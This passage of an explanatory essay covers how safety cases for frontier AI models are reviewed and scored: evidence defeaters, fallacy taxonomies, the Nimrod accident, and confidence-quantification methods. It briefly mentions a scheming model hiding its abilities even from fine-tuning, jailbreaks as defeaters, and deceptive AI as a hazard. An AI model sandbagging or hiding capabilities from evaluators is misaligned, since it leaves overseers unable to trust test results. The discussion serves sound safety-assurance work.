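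At the third stage, the reviewer asks only what the outside experts' report (E2) adds to the automated scores (E1), because both support G1 and nothing explains this. The team answers that the automated tests gave the model fixed instructions, while the experts tried to get better results from it. The reviewer asks the team to write this down.

The reviewer then opens the report and finds that the experts had ten working days and got through about half of the task list. The report lists the other tasks as "not achieved", which the team had read as "the model failed". For those tasks, E2 may show only that the experts ran out of time.

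This is an undercutting defeater, because it removes much of the reason E2 gave for thinking the model can't do those tasks. The automated scores still support G1, but they can't fill the gap, since the company hired the experts to find what automated tests miss. G2, the claim that the tests drew out what the model can do, also becomes more doubtful. The results after extra training (E3) still support G2, but they don't show what skilled people could have got the model to do with more time.

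The best repair is to give the experts more time. Otherwise, the team should narrow G1 to the tasks the experts finished, and narrow G0 to match.

In GSN, the two arrows under G1 count as a single step, so the reviewer can't draw this objection against E2's arrow alone and puts it in a written comment instead.

The reviewer found the problem only by reading the report. SCSC says that a review has "at least" four stages and adds a fifth, auditing the evidence, in which the reviewer checks that each item exists and supports the claim above it. The reviewer also judges how far to trust the evidence by asking who produced it, whether they were competent, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether any tool that generated the results is reliable. Each mistake found in the evidence is a reason to trust the rest of it less.

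The hardest part of an audit is thinking of facts that appear nowhere in the argument. SCSC gives the example of a driver doing 80 miles per hour, who is apparently breaking the speed limit. The inference fails if the car is on a private road, but a reviewer has to think of that possibility. Reviewers could search for such facts indefinitely, so SCSC asks them to use some judgement and not to demand a proof that nobody could give.

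### What software can and can't check

A program can do much of the well-formedness stage, because a diagram can be stored as a list of boxes and a list of arrows. The program finds loops by following the SupportedBy arrows down from each goal and reporting any path that returns to its starting point. It finds missing support by listing the goals with no arrow leading down from them. It can also catch two boxes with the same label, which would leave readers unsure which "G2" a comment was about.

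Bueno Momcilovic, Gallina and colleagues (2025), in *OntoGSN*, turned the formal rules of GSN Version 3 into an ontology, which is a description of a subject's concepts and their relations that a computer can reason with. It contains 468 statements and 58 rules. Once a diagram is in this form, users can ask questions such as:

- Which of the lowest goals have no evidence?
- Which items of evidence did someone add more than 180 days ago?
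- Which goals or strategies does the defeater "Jailbreak" affect? (A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.)

The question about dates seems especially useful for AI, because a company may update its model several times while the argument still relies on last year's tests.

The rules can also spread an invalid mark through a diagram. Suppose a survey finds that many novice attackers do get help from experts. The reviewer marks As1, the assumption that they don't, as invalid, and the software then marks Str1 as invalid too, because Str1 relies on As1. Marking As1 as valid wouldn't make Str1 valid, and it shouldn't, because a step needs more than true assumptions.

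But Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues state that the software checks neither the wording of a statement nor whether its meaning is valid. SCSC's extreme example of irrelevance is an argument that a system is safe because the sky is blue. A form check would accept that argument, provided each sentence was in the right kind of box. It would also miss a circular argument in which the author repeats a claim in different words, because the arrows form no loop. In diagram A, it would find that E2 is a solution correctly connected to a goal, but it wouldn't detect that the experts had run out of time.

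Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, wanted software to find faulty reasoning because reviewers were doing it by hand and their expertise was expensive. Khakzad Shahandashti (2024), in *Examining the Effectiveness of Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Identification of Defeaters*, had the language model GPT-4 Turbo propose defeaters, or objections to an argument. Proposing objections is easier than judging which of them matter, but a long list could help a reviewer who has run out of ideas.

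For now, it makes sense to run form checks before the human review, so that experts don't spend their time on missing arrows. But a manager who sees a clean report from the software might believe that the argument has passed review when only the easiest part is complete.

### Fallacies in three real safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for bad reasoning in published safety arguments. They found eight publicly available arguments and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two were about European air traffic, and the third was about a radioactive waste store in Switzerland. Working separately, two of the researchers read each argument and marked reasoning they thought was faulty, then agreed on a final list.

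| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Different fallacies on the final list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flying aircraft closer together vertically | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Storing radioactive waste in Opalinus Clay | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Managing the whole of European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault in the first case was evidence that didn't support the claim directly above it. For example, one claim was that there was enough evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, but only one of its four premises was about validity. The others were that various parts of the training had been specified, which would be equally true of a bad course.

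One version of the whole-airspace argument divided the airspace into regions and gave reasons why each was safe, but it left out what happens when a controller in one region hands an aircraft over to a controller in the next. Both reviewers noticed this.

The reviewers rarely agreed this closely. Of the 45 fallacies on the final lists, both reviewers had flagged only 8. That count overstates their disagreement, because one faulty inference kept recurring in the first case and Reviewer A stopped marking it after the first few times. But in the same case each reviewer found two examples of misleading language, and all four were different. A single reviewer is therefore likely to miss many faults, even in a document only a few pages long.

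The argument about radioactive waste, which both reviewers found the most compelling, was in bulleted prose. They read the other two as GSN diagrams. Three cases are far too few to show that prose is better, but they show that GSN doesn't prevent bad reasoning. The researchers judged only the arguments, not whether the systems were safe, and both air traffic cases were preliminary.

Greenwell and colleagues combined their findings with five existing lists of fallacies. They ended up with eight groups containing 33 fallacies that seemed likely to appear in safety arguments. The examples here are invented.

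| Group | What goes wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Circular reasoning | The claim is one of its own premises, or true by definition. | "The model gives no harmful help. Harmful help is whatever our filter blocks." |
| Diversionary arguments | Irrelevant material distracts from a weak claim. | Forty pages on company values and one on hacking tests |
| Fallacious appeals | The author cites an irrelevant authority or comparison. | "Our competitors test their models this way." |
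| Mathematical fallacies | The author misuses probability or statistics. | "It failed all three tasks, so it would fail any task." |
| Unsupported assertions | A claim has no evidence. | "Our staff would notice an attack." |
| Anecdotal arguments | The claim holds in some cases, and the author doesn't show that it holds in general. | "One beginner tried it and got nowhere." |
| Omission of key evidence | The argument lacks something that it needs. | Tests of each safeguard alone, but none of them together |
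| Linguistic fallacies | The wording misleads. | "The model refuses hacking requests", without saying how many |

A reviewer can use the groups that match the type of argument as a checklist, which is easier than remembering 33 names.

The researchers left out some well-known fallacies because they thought safety engineers were unlikely to commit them in writing. One was wishful thinking, or believing a claim because one wants it to be true. They were probably right that nobody would put this reasoning in a box, but it can still affect what people write there.

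### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reported on the accident for the British government. According to Risktec's summary of the findings, *The folly of 'paper safety'*, fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and caught fire on a hot pipe. Design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 all played a crucial part.

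The aircraft had a recent safety case. According to Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, BAE Systems wrote the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case missed dangers including the fire risks from the hot-air duct and the in-flight refuelling equipment.

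He blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Anyone who starts with this belief will see a safety case as a document to complete, and won't expect to discover anything while writing it.

Written out as an argument, the assumption would not have survived a review:

> Premise: The Nimrod has flown successfully for 30 years.
>
> Conclusion: The Nimrod is safe.

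Flights before 1989 are less relevant because the aircraft's design was different then. Engineers introduced the last of the three design flaws that year, so by 2001 the aircraft had flown with all of them for only about 12 years. The argument also omits earlier incidents that Risktec says should have been a "wake up call", and ignoring available counter-evidence is one of the 33 fallacies. Even a spotless record can't rule out a rare accident that happens only when several things go wrong together.

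An independent adviser didn't solve the problem. Khakzad Shahandashti notes that the investigation found the "safe anyway" assumption among all the organisations and individuals involved. An adviser from another company provides little protection if they share the author's starting assumption.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss of the aircraft. This is easier to judge in hindsight, because investigators know where the fire started and can look for a matching hazard. But a safety case is meant to find such hazards before they cause an accident, as Haddon-Cave wrote in a passage of the review quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

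### Confirmation bias and the challenger

The attitude behind the Nimrod safety case is an example of confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson warned about this tendency to look only for evidence that a system is safe. Hawkins thinks that treating the work as paperwork makes the bias worse, and so does writing the safety case after the engineers have finished the system, when finding a serious fault would be expensive.

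His remedy is for the author to play the challenger from the start. After drawing each level of the argument, the author tries to defeat it, and draws the next level only after dealing with the serious challenges.

Hawkins demonstrates this on a pump that gives patients insulin. The first level of the argument says that the pump is safe because its makers have dealt with three hazards: too little blood sugar, too much blood sugar, and infection. The author then looks for ways in which this could be wrong, and finds five:

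| Challenge | Response |
| --- | --- |
| The design document may not match the pumps that leave the factory. | Add an argument about how engineers wrote and checked the document. |
| Someone may modify a pump. | Reject the challenge, because tests show that the pump is tamper-proof. |
| Hospitals may use the pump in ways that nobody planned. | Add an argument about training and audits in hospitals. |
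| The list of hazards may be incomplete. | Argue that the search was thorough, and have users report new hazards. |
| Patients have had allergic reactions to the materials in earlier pumps. | Add the hazard to the list, and a new goal to the argument. |

The last challenge led the author to notice, before developing the rest of the diagram, that the argument was missing a hazard. It also shows that the fourth was a real problem.

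Hawkins recommends keeping a record of defeated challenges, in a separate view if they clutter the diagram. Without this record, a reader can't tell that anyone considered the possibility of tampering, and the next reviewer may raise it again.

An author playing the challenger may still miss whatever they missed while writing, such as allergic reactions. Hawkins partly addresses this by also requiring independent review, which can bring in counter-evidence from elsewhere. SCSC is more optimistic about self-review, arguing that the people who know a system best are often the hardest to convince that it is safe. That may be true of engineers who can speak freely, but the Nimrod case shows that long familiarity can also make people complacent. Hawkins's evidence is one worked example, and he says that other people still need to try the method on larger systems.

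A stronger version assigns someone else to argue the other side, as OpenAI's dissent reports do. An influential early paper on AI safety cases, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, went further and suggested weighing each safety case against a "risk case", which argues that the system is too dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases began as a replacement for safety cases, not an addition to them, and that the Ministry of Defence considered the idea and rejected it. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the two would work badly together. A rival author has an incentive to find what the first one missed, and the Nimrod safety case had no such author.

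### The 2026 criticism of AI safety cases

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York presented a broader criticism at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. AI researchers often recommend safety cases because safety cases have worked in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The York group argues that this record is relevant only if AI developers adopt the methods behind it, and thinks developers have mostly borrowed the name and the basic idea. The group also notes that none of the AI safety case papers it lists had been through formal peer review, probably because the field moves so fast.

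Claim C2.2 in the cyber template, for example, is that the system "poses no risk of novel cyberattacks". Feakins and colleagues object that the evidence sits directly under this claim, with no argument in between. In the four-stage review, this is a failure of expressive sufficiency, because nothing explains how the evidence supports the claim. Barrett and colleagues expand the branch to add the missing steps, but several of those steps are doubtful.

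The main criticism is that AI safety cases start too late. In the York group's description, a developer trains a model, tests it for dangerous behaviour, finds none, and argues that it is therefore safe to release. Aircraft engineers also test their designs, but they argue that an aircraft is safe because of design decisions they made from the beginning to reduce the chance of a crash, not because it didn't crash in the tests. Equivalent decisions for AI would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a type of model whose reasoning people can't read.

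If this is right, it changes what a reviewer should look for. Diagram A would pass the structural checks, but all its evidence comes from tests on a finished model. A York reviewer would ask what the company did during training to make the model less useful to attackers, and diagram A doesn't include that information.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because AI developers know much less about how a training decision will affect what a model does than engineers know about why a thicker wing spar is stronger. AI developers therefore have to rely more on tests. Feakins and colleagues accept that some engineering methods won't transfer, including mathematical proofs of how software behaves, which are difficult even for much simpler programs. They also grant that AI researchers' tests are rigorous and belong in a safety case. But they argue that a safety case should include more than tests,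 and this still holds when developers have to rely on tests more. OpenAI's guidelines, which apply during training, are a step towards including more than tests.

They also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality that confirms a decision someone has already made. Ryan Greenblatt shares this worry, but he argued on the AI safety group Redwood Research's blog in 2025 that developers should publish risk reports instead. He thinks that writing a safety case harms people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. The York group responds that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so developers should write safety cases properly rather than abandon them. The Nimrod accident offers some support for both views. The aircraft's safety case was worthless, as Greenblatt might expect, but the official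 investigation concluded that a good one would have prevented the accident.

Feakins and colleagues end with their own GSN diagram, whose main goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They consider two dangers, deceptive AI and help with weapons of mass destruction, and base the argument for each on what the developer does during development, at release and afterwards. This is better than arguing from tests alone. But they acknowledge that there are many other possible dangers, so a reviewer would send the diagram back as incomplete. An illustration doesn't need to be complete, but a developer who copied this one would have to add the other dangers or narrow the main goal.

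## Calculating how much confidence a diagram supports

A reviewer who finds no serious fault in a diagram may still doubt many of its boxes. The manager deciding on a release would like a single figure that takes all those doubts into account, such as "we're 95% confident in G0". Confidence here means how strongly the argument entitles someone to believe the main claim. The usual way to calculate it is to estimate a probability for each leaf claim and then work up the diagram to the main claim.

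Confidence in a claim is different from a probability stated inside the claim. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to trust in a weather forecaster whose sunny forecasts are wrong one time in 20. The forecast is "sunny", and confidence in it is 95%. Similarly, a reader might be only 95% confident in the argument that the yearly chance of a disaster is below one in ten million.

That remaining 5% can matter more than the claim itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a formula for the overall risk *R*, where *p* is the probability that the argument is correct:

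*R* = *p* × (risk if the argument is correct) + (1 − *p*) × (risk if it isn't)

Suppose the risk is one in ten million if the argument is correct and one in a hundred if it isn't. If *p*, the probability that the argument is correct, is 95%, the overall risk is about one in 2,000, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

### Why soundness comes before numbers

In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging assurance cases, reviewers calculate confidence last. They first check that the steps between claims are deductive and that the evidence for each leaf claim is strong enough to treat the claim as true. They then search for defeaters, and answer each one or show that the risk it leaves is negligible. If a serious defeater remains, they repair the argument before calculating anything.

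This order matters because arithmetic can't reveal a bad argument. SCSC's example of an irrelevant argument was that a system is safe because the sky is blue. The leaf claim is almost certainly true, so a rule that passes confidence up the arrows would make the safety claim almost certain too.

Reviewers also have to check what the evidence contributes, because a claim can be probable for reasons that have nothing to do with the test. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby use is

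log [ P(*E* if *C* is true) / P(*E* if *C* is false) ]

where *C* is the claim and *E* the evidence. On a test machine with no internet connection, where the manager's assistant was bound to fail all 40 hacking tasks, both probabilities are 1 and the measure is zero. The manager might still be 90% sure of the claim, but not because of the test.

Once an argument passes these checks, every claim in it counts as true, whether its probability is 90% or 99.99%. Attaching probabilities to the claims shows that difference.

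### Two rules for a claim that needs all its supports

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), an early description of the method, gives two rules for combining probabilities. Suppose the argument for a claim *C* works only if its supports *S₁* to *Sₙ* and a side-claim *W* are all true.

The product rule starts from a basic law of probability:

P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* if *A* is true)

If *A* and *B* are independent, learning that *A* is true doesn't change the probability of *B*, so the last term is just P(*B*). Applying this to one support after another gives

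confidence in *C* = P(*W*) × P(*S₁*) × … × P(*Sₙ*)

The sum-of-doubts rule needs no assumption about independence. Doubt is 1 minus confidence. The argument fails if at least one of its supports is false, and the probability of that can't be more than all the separate doubts added together. Therefore

confidence in *C* ≥ 1 − (doubt in *W* + doubt in *S₁* + … + doubt in *Sₙ*)

If two supports are each 90% likely to be true, the sum-of-doubts rule guarantees at least an 80% chance that both are true. If the supports are independent, both are false 1% of the time, and adding the doubts counts that 1% twice. The actual doubt is therefore 19%, which leaves 81%, the same as the product rule gives. If the supports are always true or false together, the chance that both are true is 90%.

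The bound is exact only when no two supports can be false at the same time (mutual exclusivity). Barrett and colleagues mistakenly give the condition as independence, but independent supports can be false together. This error doesn't affect their inequality or their results.

### The seven-day claim in numbers

Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on their fragment of the cyber template, which claims that detecting a new type of attack and taking the AI offline takes at most 7 days. They made up the probabilities for illustration:

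| Activity | Claim, given its evidence | Side-claim | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting the attack | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Revising the safety case | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Taking the AI offline | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

They gave 0.8 to the side-claim at the top, that the activities follow each other without delay. The product rule then gives

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17

or roughly 0.2. The seven doubts add up to 1.5, so the sum-of-doubts rule gives −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0. A result of 0 doesn't mean that the 7-day claim is false, only that the rule can't guarantee any confidence in it.

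They also worked backwards from a target of 95%. If all seven numbers are equal, the product rule requires *p*⁷ = 0.95 and the sum-of-doubts rule requires 7 × (1 − *p*) = 0.05. Both give a *p* of about 99.3%. This result is more informative than the totals because it doesn't depend on the invented values. One of the seven claims is that executives would shut down a profitable system within a day, and it's hard to see what evidence could make anyone 99.3% sure of that. A full safety case has many more than seven parts, and 95% may be far too low for a serious danger.

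By December 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either rule for general use. Both rules produce very low totals for large arguments and take little account of how the argument works. But they think the product rule is right for this fragment, because the activities happen in order. The estimate for revising the safety case already assumes that someone has detected the attack, and the estimate for the shutdown assumes both earlier activities. Basic probability allows such estimates to be multiplied without assuming independence. Their result is 21.772%, which leaves out the side-claim about delay.

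This works only if the people making the estimates assume the earlier steps have happened. Barrett and colleagues point out that one team and one budget might cover all three activities. A team that detects an attack in time is probably well staffed, which makes a prompt shutdown more likely too. Someone who estimates each activity on its own would miss that, and the product of the estimates would be too low.

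### Why a more detailed diagram gets a lower total

Suppose the team behind diagram A gives a probability of 95% to each of three statements: G1, G2 and the assumption As1. The product is 0.86. An engineer then redraws the argument with twelve statements and gives each one 95% as well. The product is now 0.54, although the model and the tests have not changed.

If the twelve statements together have the same content as the original three, the totals should match, and each of the twelve should have had a probability of about 98.7%. People who think in round numbers are unlikely to make that adjustment. But the engineer may instead have written down premises that the team had been relying on without noticing, in which case the 0.86 was too high. Nobody can tell from the two totals which of these happened.

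Barrett and colleagues note that a more thorough safety case tends to score lower. Ranking diagrams by their totals would therefore reward authors for leaving things out. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise a result by hand to allow for this, but they choose the size of the correction themselves, so an assessor who wants a higher total can choose a larger correction.

Comparing two versions of the same diagram is safer, because most of the boxes stay the same. Barrett and colleagues consider two defeaters in their fragment: some past attacks went unnoticed for weeks, and staff may not follow the shutdown protocol under pressure. They assume that answering the detection objection would raise one leaf from 0.6 to 0.85, which would lift the total from 0.17 to 0.25, and that answering the protocol objection would raise another leaf from 0.8 to 0.9, which would lift the total only to 0.20. On these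 figures, the company gains more from investigating detection, even though nobody should trust the 0.17 itself.

### Carlsmith's chain and the multiple-stage fallacy

The same arithmetic applies to Carlsmith's argument that AI will disempower humanity. Each of his six premises assumes the earlier ones, so their probabilities can be multiplied. His original total of about 5% is the product of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. He later raised the total to more than 10%. Raising only the two 40% figures to 56% would be enough for a change that large.

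Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argues that estimates of this kind tend to be too low, and calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages an outcome has to pass through, gives each a reasonable-looking probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. By listing enough stages, they can make almost any outcome look unlikely.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities can go wrong in three ways. First, people may not fully imagine that the earlier stages have happened. For example, a reader who pictures today's chatbots when judging premise 5 will give too low a figure. Second, people may hesitate to say 95% or 98% about anything uncertain. If each of six premises deserves 90%, the product is 53%, but a cautious reader who gives each 75% gets 18%. Third, the outcome might come about by a route that skips some of the stages.

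The reply is that multiplying isn't itself a fallacy. If the six conditional estimates are right, their product is right for that route, and a critic who thinks it's too low should say which estimate to raise. Not breaking the argument into stages is also risky, because a detailed story often sounds more likely than it is. Estimating each step separately can correct for that.

Both sides are partly right. As a quick check, an author can estimate the conclusion's probability directly, then with three premises, and then with six. If the answers differ a lot, at least one is wrong, and the author has to work out why before publishing any of them.

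### When one line of support can replace another

So far, every support has been necessary. If either of two lines of support would be enough alone, the claim loses its support only when both fail, so you multiply the probabilities that each line fails instead of the probabilities that each holds.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of showing that a program contains no unreachable code (leftover instructions that should never run). Testing gives 95% confidence, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If their failures are independent, the combined doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence rises to 99.5%.

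The result depends heavily on assuming the lines of support are independent. Two lines at 49% each give 74% by this rule, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if they hold in exactly the same cases, to 98%, if they never hold together.

Bloomfield and Rushby put independence in a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it. If that is 90%, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%, which is less than testing gave alone. That can't be right, because adding a second good check shouldn't make anyone less confident. The multiplication treats the support as worthless if the two methods turn out not to be independent, when testing would still give 95%. Allowing for that gives

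0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% ≈ 99%

Their paper has other rules for other kinds of step. Here is what six of them give for the same three supports, at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

| How the supports relate to the claim | Result |
| --- | --- |
| All are necessary, with nothing known about how they are connected (sum of doubts) | 0.55 |
| All are necessary and independent (product) | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before, with conditional estimates of 0.89 and 0.95 for the last two | 0.76 |
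| Each deals with a separate, equally large share of the risk (average) | 0.85 |
| One covers everything that the others cover (maximum) | 0.90 |
| Any one is enough, and their failures are independent (product of doubts) | 0.997 |

The choice of rule affects the calculated confidence far more than small changes in the inputs do. A GSN diagram of the argument could look the same in all six cases, so the author has to state which relationship they mean.

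If the main claim is that the company has dealt with every hazard, confidence in it should be no higher than confidence in the weakest claim about a single hazard, which has a confidence of 0.80 here. The average, 0.85, is too high for the main claim and makes sense only for a different one, such as the claim that the company has dealt with whichever hazard arises next.

### Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory

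A Bayesian network can represent partly connected supports. In the review of diagram A, one possible problem was that the automated tests (E1) and the outside experts (E2) used the same scoring script. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a bug in the script makes both results misleading. If there is no bug, each result has a separate 10% chance of being misleading.

Taken alone, each result has a 14.5% chance of being misleading. Someone who treats them as independent will put the chance that both are misleading at 2.1%. A network with a box for the script gives

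5% + 95% × 10% × 10% ≈ 6%

which is nearly three times as much. It also shows the team what to do. If someone checks the script and finds no bug, the figure falls to 1%.

The drawback is that someone has to decide what depends on what, and then estimate many more probabilities. A box with five others pointing to it needs 32 probabilities. Software can't derive a good network from the safety diagram, because the diagram's arrows show what supports a claim but not which supports might fail together. Bloomfield and Rushby call building a network "a creative act". They suggest using networks only for steps with complicated connections, and admit that they made up the numbers in their own example.

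A probability of 50% can mean either a well-tested coin or complete ignorance. Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes the two by letting the assessor leave some belief uncommitted. For G2, the claim that the tests drew out what the model can do, the assessor might assign 0.6 to "true", 0.1 to "false" and 0.3 to "don't know". Belief in G2 is then 0.6, and its plausibility, which is 1 minus the belief that it's false, is 0.9.

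Dempster's rule combines two independent sources. Suppose another assessor assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The rule multiplies every pair of opinions:

| Result | Calculation | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.63 |
| False | 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Don't know | 0.3 × 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Contradiction | 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.17 |

It then discards the contradiction and divides the rest by 0.83, so that the totals add up to 1 again. Belief in G2 rises to 0.76. The rule has therefore discarded the disagreement between the assessors, which may be what the company most needs to know about.

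Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Dempster's rule, which can give different answers from the same opinions. Bloomfield and Rushby take this as a sign that the details remain unsettled. They prefer to deal with disbelief through defeaters, before calculating anything. That seems better for a safety case, because a reason to disbelieve a claim needs an answer and shouldn't just lower a score.

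### NASA's test of twelve methods

Working at NASA's Langley Research Center, Graydon and Holloway examined twelve published methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. For each method, they tried to reproduce its published example and then looked for a similar argument on which the method gave an implausible answer.

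They found such an argument for nine of the twelve. That doesn't clear the other three, since two had no example they could reproduce and the third had one unsuitable for building variants.

Graydon and Holloway's counterexample to Shuichiro Yamamoto's weighted-average method is simple enough to check by hand. The method scores each claim from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied), and a higher claim's score is the weighted average of the scores of the claims below it. Graydon and Holloway applied it to an argument that a system is safe because engineers have identified all its significant hazards and dealt with each one. There are ten hazards, and all the weights are equal.

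The evidence is excellent for nine of the hazards, which score 2. For the tenth, the only evidence is the opinion of the responsible engineer, who thinks that the hazard probably isn't under control. It scores −1. The claim that engineers have dealt with all the hazards therefore gets

(9 × 2 − 1) / 10 = 1.7

The claim that they have identified all the hazards scores 2, so the main claim gets (2 + 1.7) / 2 = 1.85. This is close to the maximum, even though the system's own engineer thinks it has an uncontrolled hazard.

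Now suppose the engineers describe the nine well-controlled hazards as one broad hazard. The system and the evidence are the same, but the average over hazards becomes (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5, and the main claim drops to 1.25. Averaging therefore gives a higher total when well-controlled hazards are split into more boxes, whereas extra boxes lower the total under the product rule.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that an Assurance 2.0 assessment would never get as far as the calculation, because reviewers would first reject the claim about the tenth hazard. That is a fair answer when the flaw is so glaring, but it's less reassuring when a weak claim is just good enough to pass. On the grouping, they say that sensible authors would divide an argument along natural lines. A firmer answer is to weight each hazard by its share of the risk, as they do in their own rule. The nine hazards then keep the same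 total weight however the engineers group them, although the average can still hide the weak claim about the tenth.

Graydon and Holloway also examined a method based on Bayesian networks. When they lowered the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bayesian networks can model dependence well, but this one came from a standard pattern that gave far too little weight to whether the list was complete.

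The study also found very little evidence for any of the methods. Most papers offered one worked example with a plausible result. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but the published papers didn't report whether the team tested the method on the same data it had used to adjust it. Another team surveyed 21 safety experts after a presentation. Thirteen agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby's newer rules avoid several of the counterexamples, but their paper reports no experiment with assessors.

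### Asking a panel of language models

All these methods need someone to supply probabilities for the leaf claims. The Delphi method is an established way to collect such judgements. Experts make separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds.

Barrett and colleagues tried this with a language model in place of the experts. They ran 50 copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and gave each one a role, such as an economist or a technology futurist. Each copy estimated the probability of an event, then received a summary of the answers before the next round. The process stopped after five rounds, or sooner if the standard deviation of the estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds.

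The panel was validated on 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. They were posted after 1 December 2023, and the model's training data ended in October 2023, so the data couldn't have included the answers. The panel was better calibrated than the Metaculus forecasters, which means that events it rated 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time, even though the forecasters had more recent news.

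This is encouraging, but calibration is a limited test. If 40 of the 100 events happened, a panel that answered "40%" to every question would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The panel's answers were less extreme than the forecasters'. Questions about world events are also quite different from questions about whether a company's tests are adequate, and nobody has a set of resolved safety claims to check the panel against.

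Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about the eight defeaters in the cyber template. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a scheming model could hide its abilities even from fine-tuning, at 19%. Over ten runs, the answers for each defeater had a standard deviation of 4 to 7 percentage points.

They present this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose estimates vary and are hard for outsiders to reproduce. But repeating a process shows only whether its answers are consistent. Fifty copies of one model share the same training data and blind spots, and telling one of them to be an economist doesn't give it any evidence that the others lack. Giving more weight to copies whose answers stay the same makes this worse, since a copy can be consistently wrong.

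The wording of the questions may explain some of the results. The published table lists a probability of 66% for the defeater "Evaluators may bias tasks under pressure". It's almost certain that they *may*, so it isn't clear what the 66% refers to, and a human expert might have asked what was meant. The seven figures also differ so little, compared with how much they vary between runs, that they don't much help a company decide which defeater to investigate first.

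The panel could still be useful for finding disagreements. On the Metaculus questions, its answers tended to be wrong more often when the copies disagreed, although the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. A company could send the questions the copies disagree on to human experts. Barrett and colleagues expect people to remain on such panels for now, with or without help from a model.

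## Comparing two diagrams of the same question

In the comments on *Causal diagrams of the paths to existential catastrophe* (Aird, Shovelain and Kristoffersson, 2020), a reader asked Michael Aird how to compare two researchers' diagrams of the same risk, and suggested looking for the first difference along the causal path. The reader pointed out that even people who describe their views clearly can talk past each other if they can't see where they differ.

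Aird answered that it depends on what the researchers disagree about. If they disagree about which paths exist, their diagrams will differ. For example, one researcher might draw an arrow from the first harm straight to extinction, while the other leaves it out because they hadn't thought of that path or had dismissed it as too unlikely. But if they disagree only about how likely each step is, their diagrams will look the same, and they will have to go through the diagram together or put a probability on each arrow.

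Two diagrams can give the same overall risk but different probabilities for the steps leading to it. Suppose two researchers both put the risk of catastrophe from an engineered pathogen at 1%. One thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will develop the pathogen and a 2% chance that catastrophe will follow if they do. The other puts these chances at 2% and 50%. The first researcher may want to spend money on containing outbreaks, and the second on preventing the pathogen's development.

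Aird's advice works when the diagrams are small and their authors can talk to each other. For larger diagrams, or when an author isn't available, a procedure helps.

### A procedure, and a second diagram to try it on

Suppose a second team at the company argues for the same claim as diagram A, about the same model. This team's argument, diagram B, is also invented:

```
          +-----------------------------------------------+
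          | G0  The deployed model gives novice attackers |
          |     no material help beyond public tools.     |
          +-----------------------------------------------+
                |                                   |
                v                                   v
+-------------------------------+   +-------------------------------+
| G1  The model fails the tasks |   | G2  The tests drew out what   |
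|     for which a novice would  |   |     the model can do.         |
|     need help.                |   |                               |
+-------------------------------+   +-------------------------------+
                |                       |                   |
                v                       v                   v
        ( E1 Automated )        ( E2 Report of )  ( E4 Comparison of  )
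        ( test scores  )        ( outside      )  ( prompting methods )
        (              )        ( expert team  )  (                   )
```

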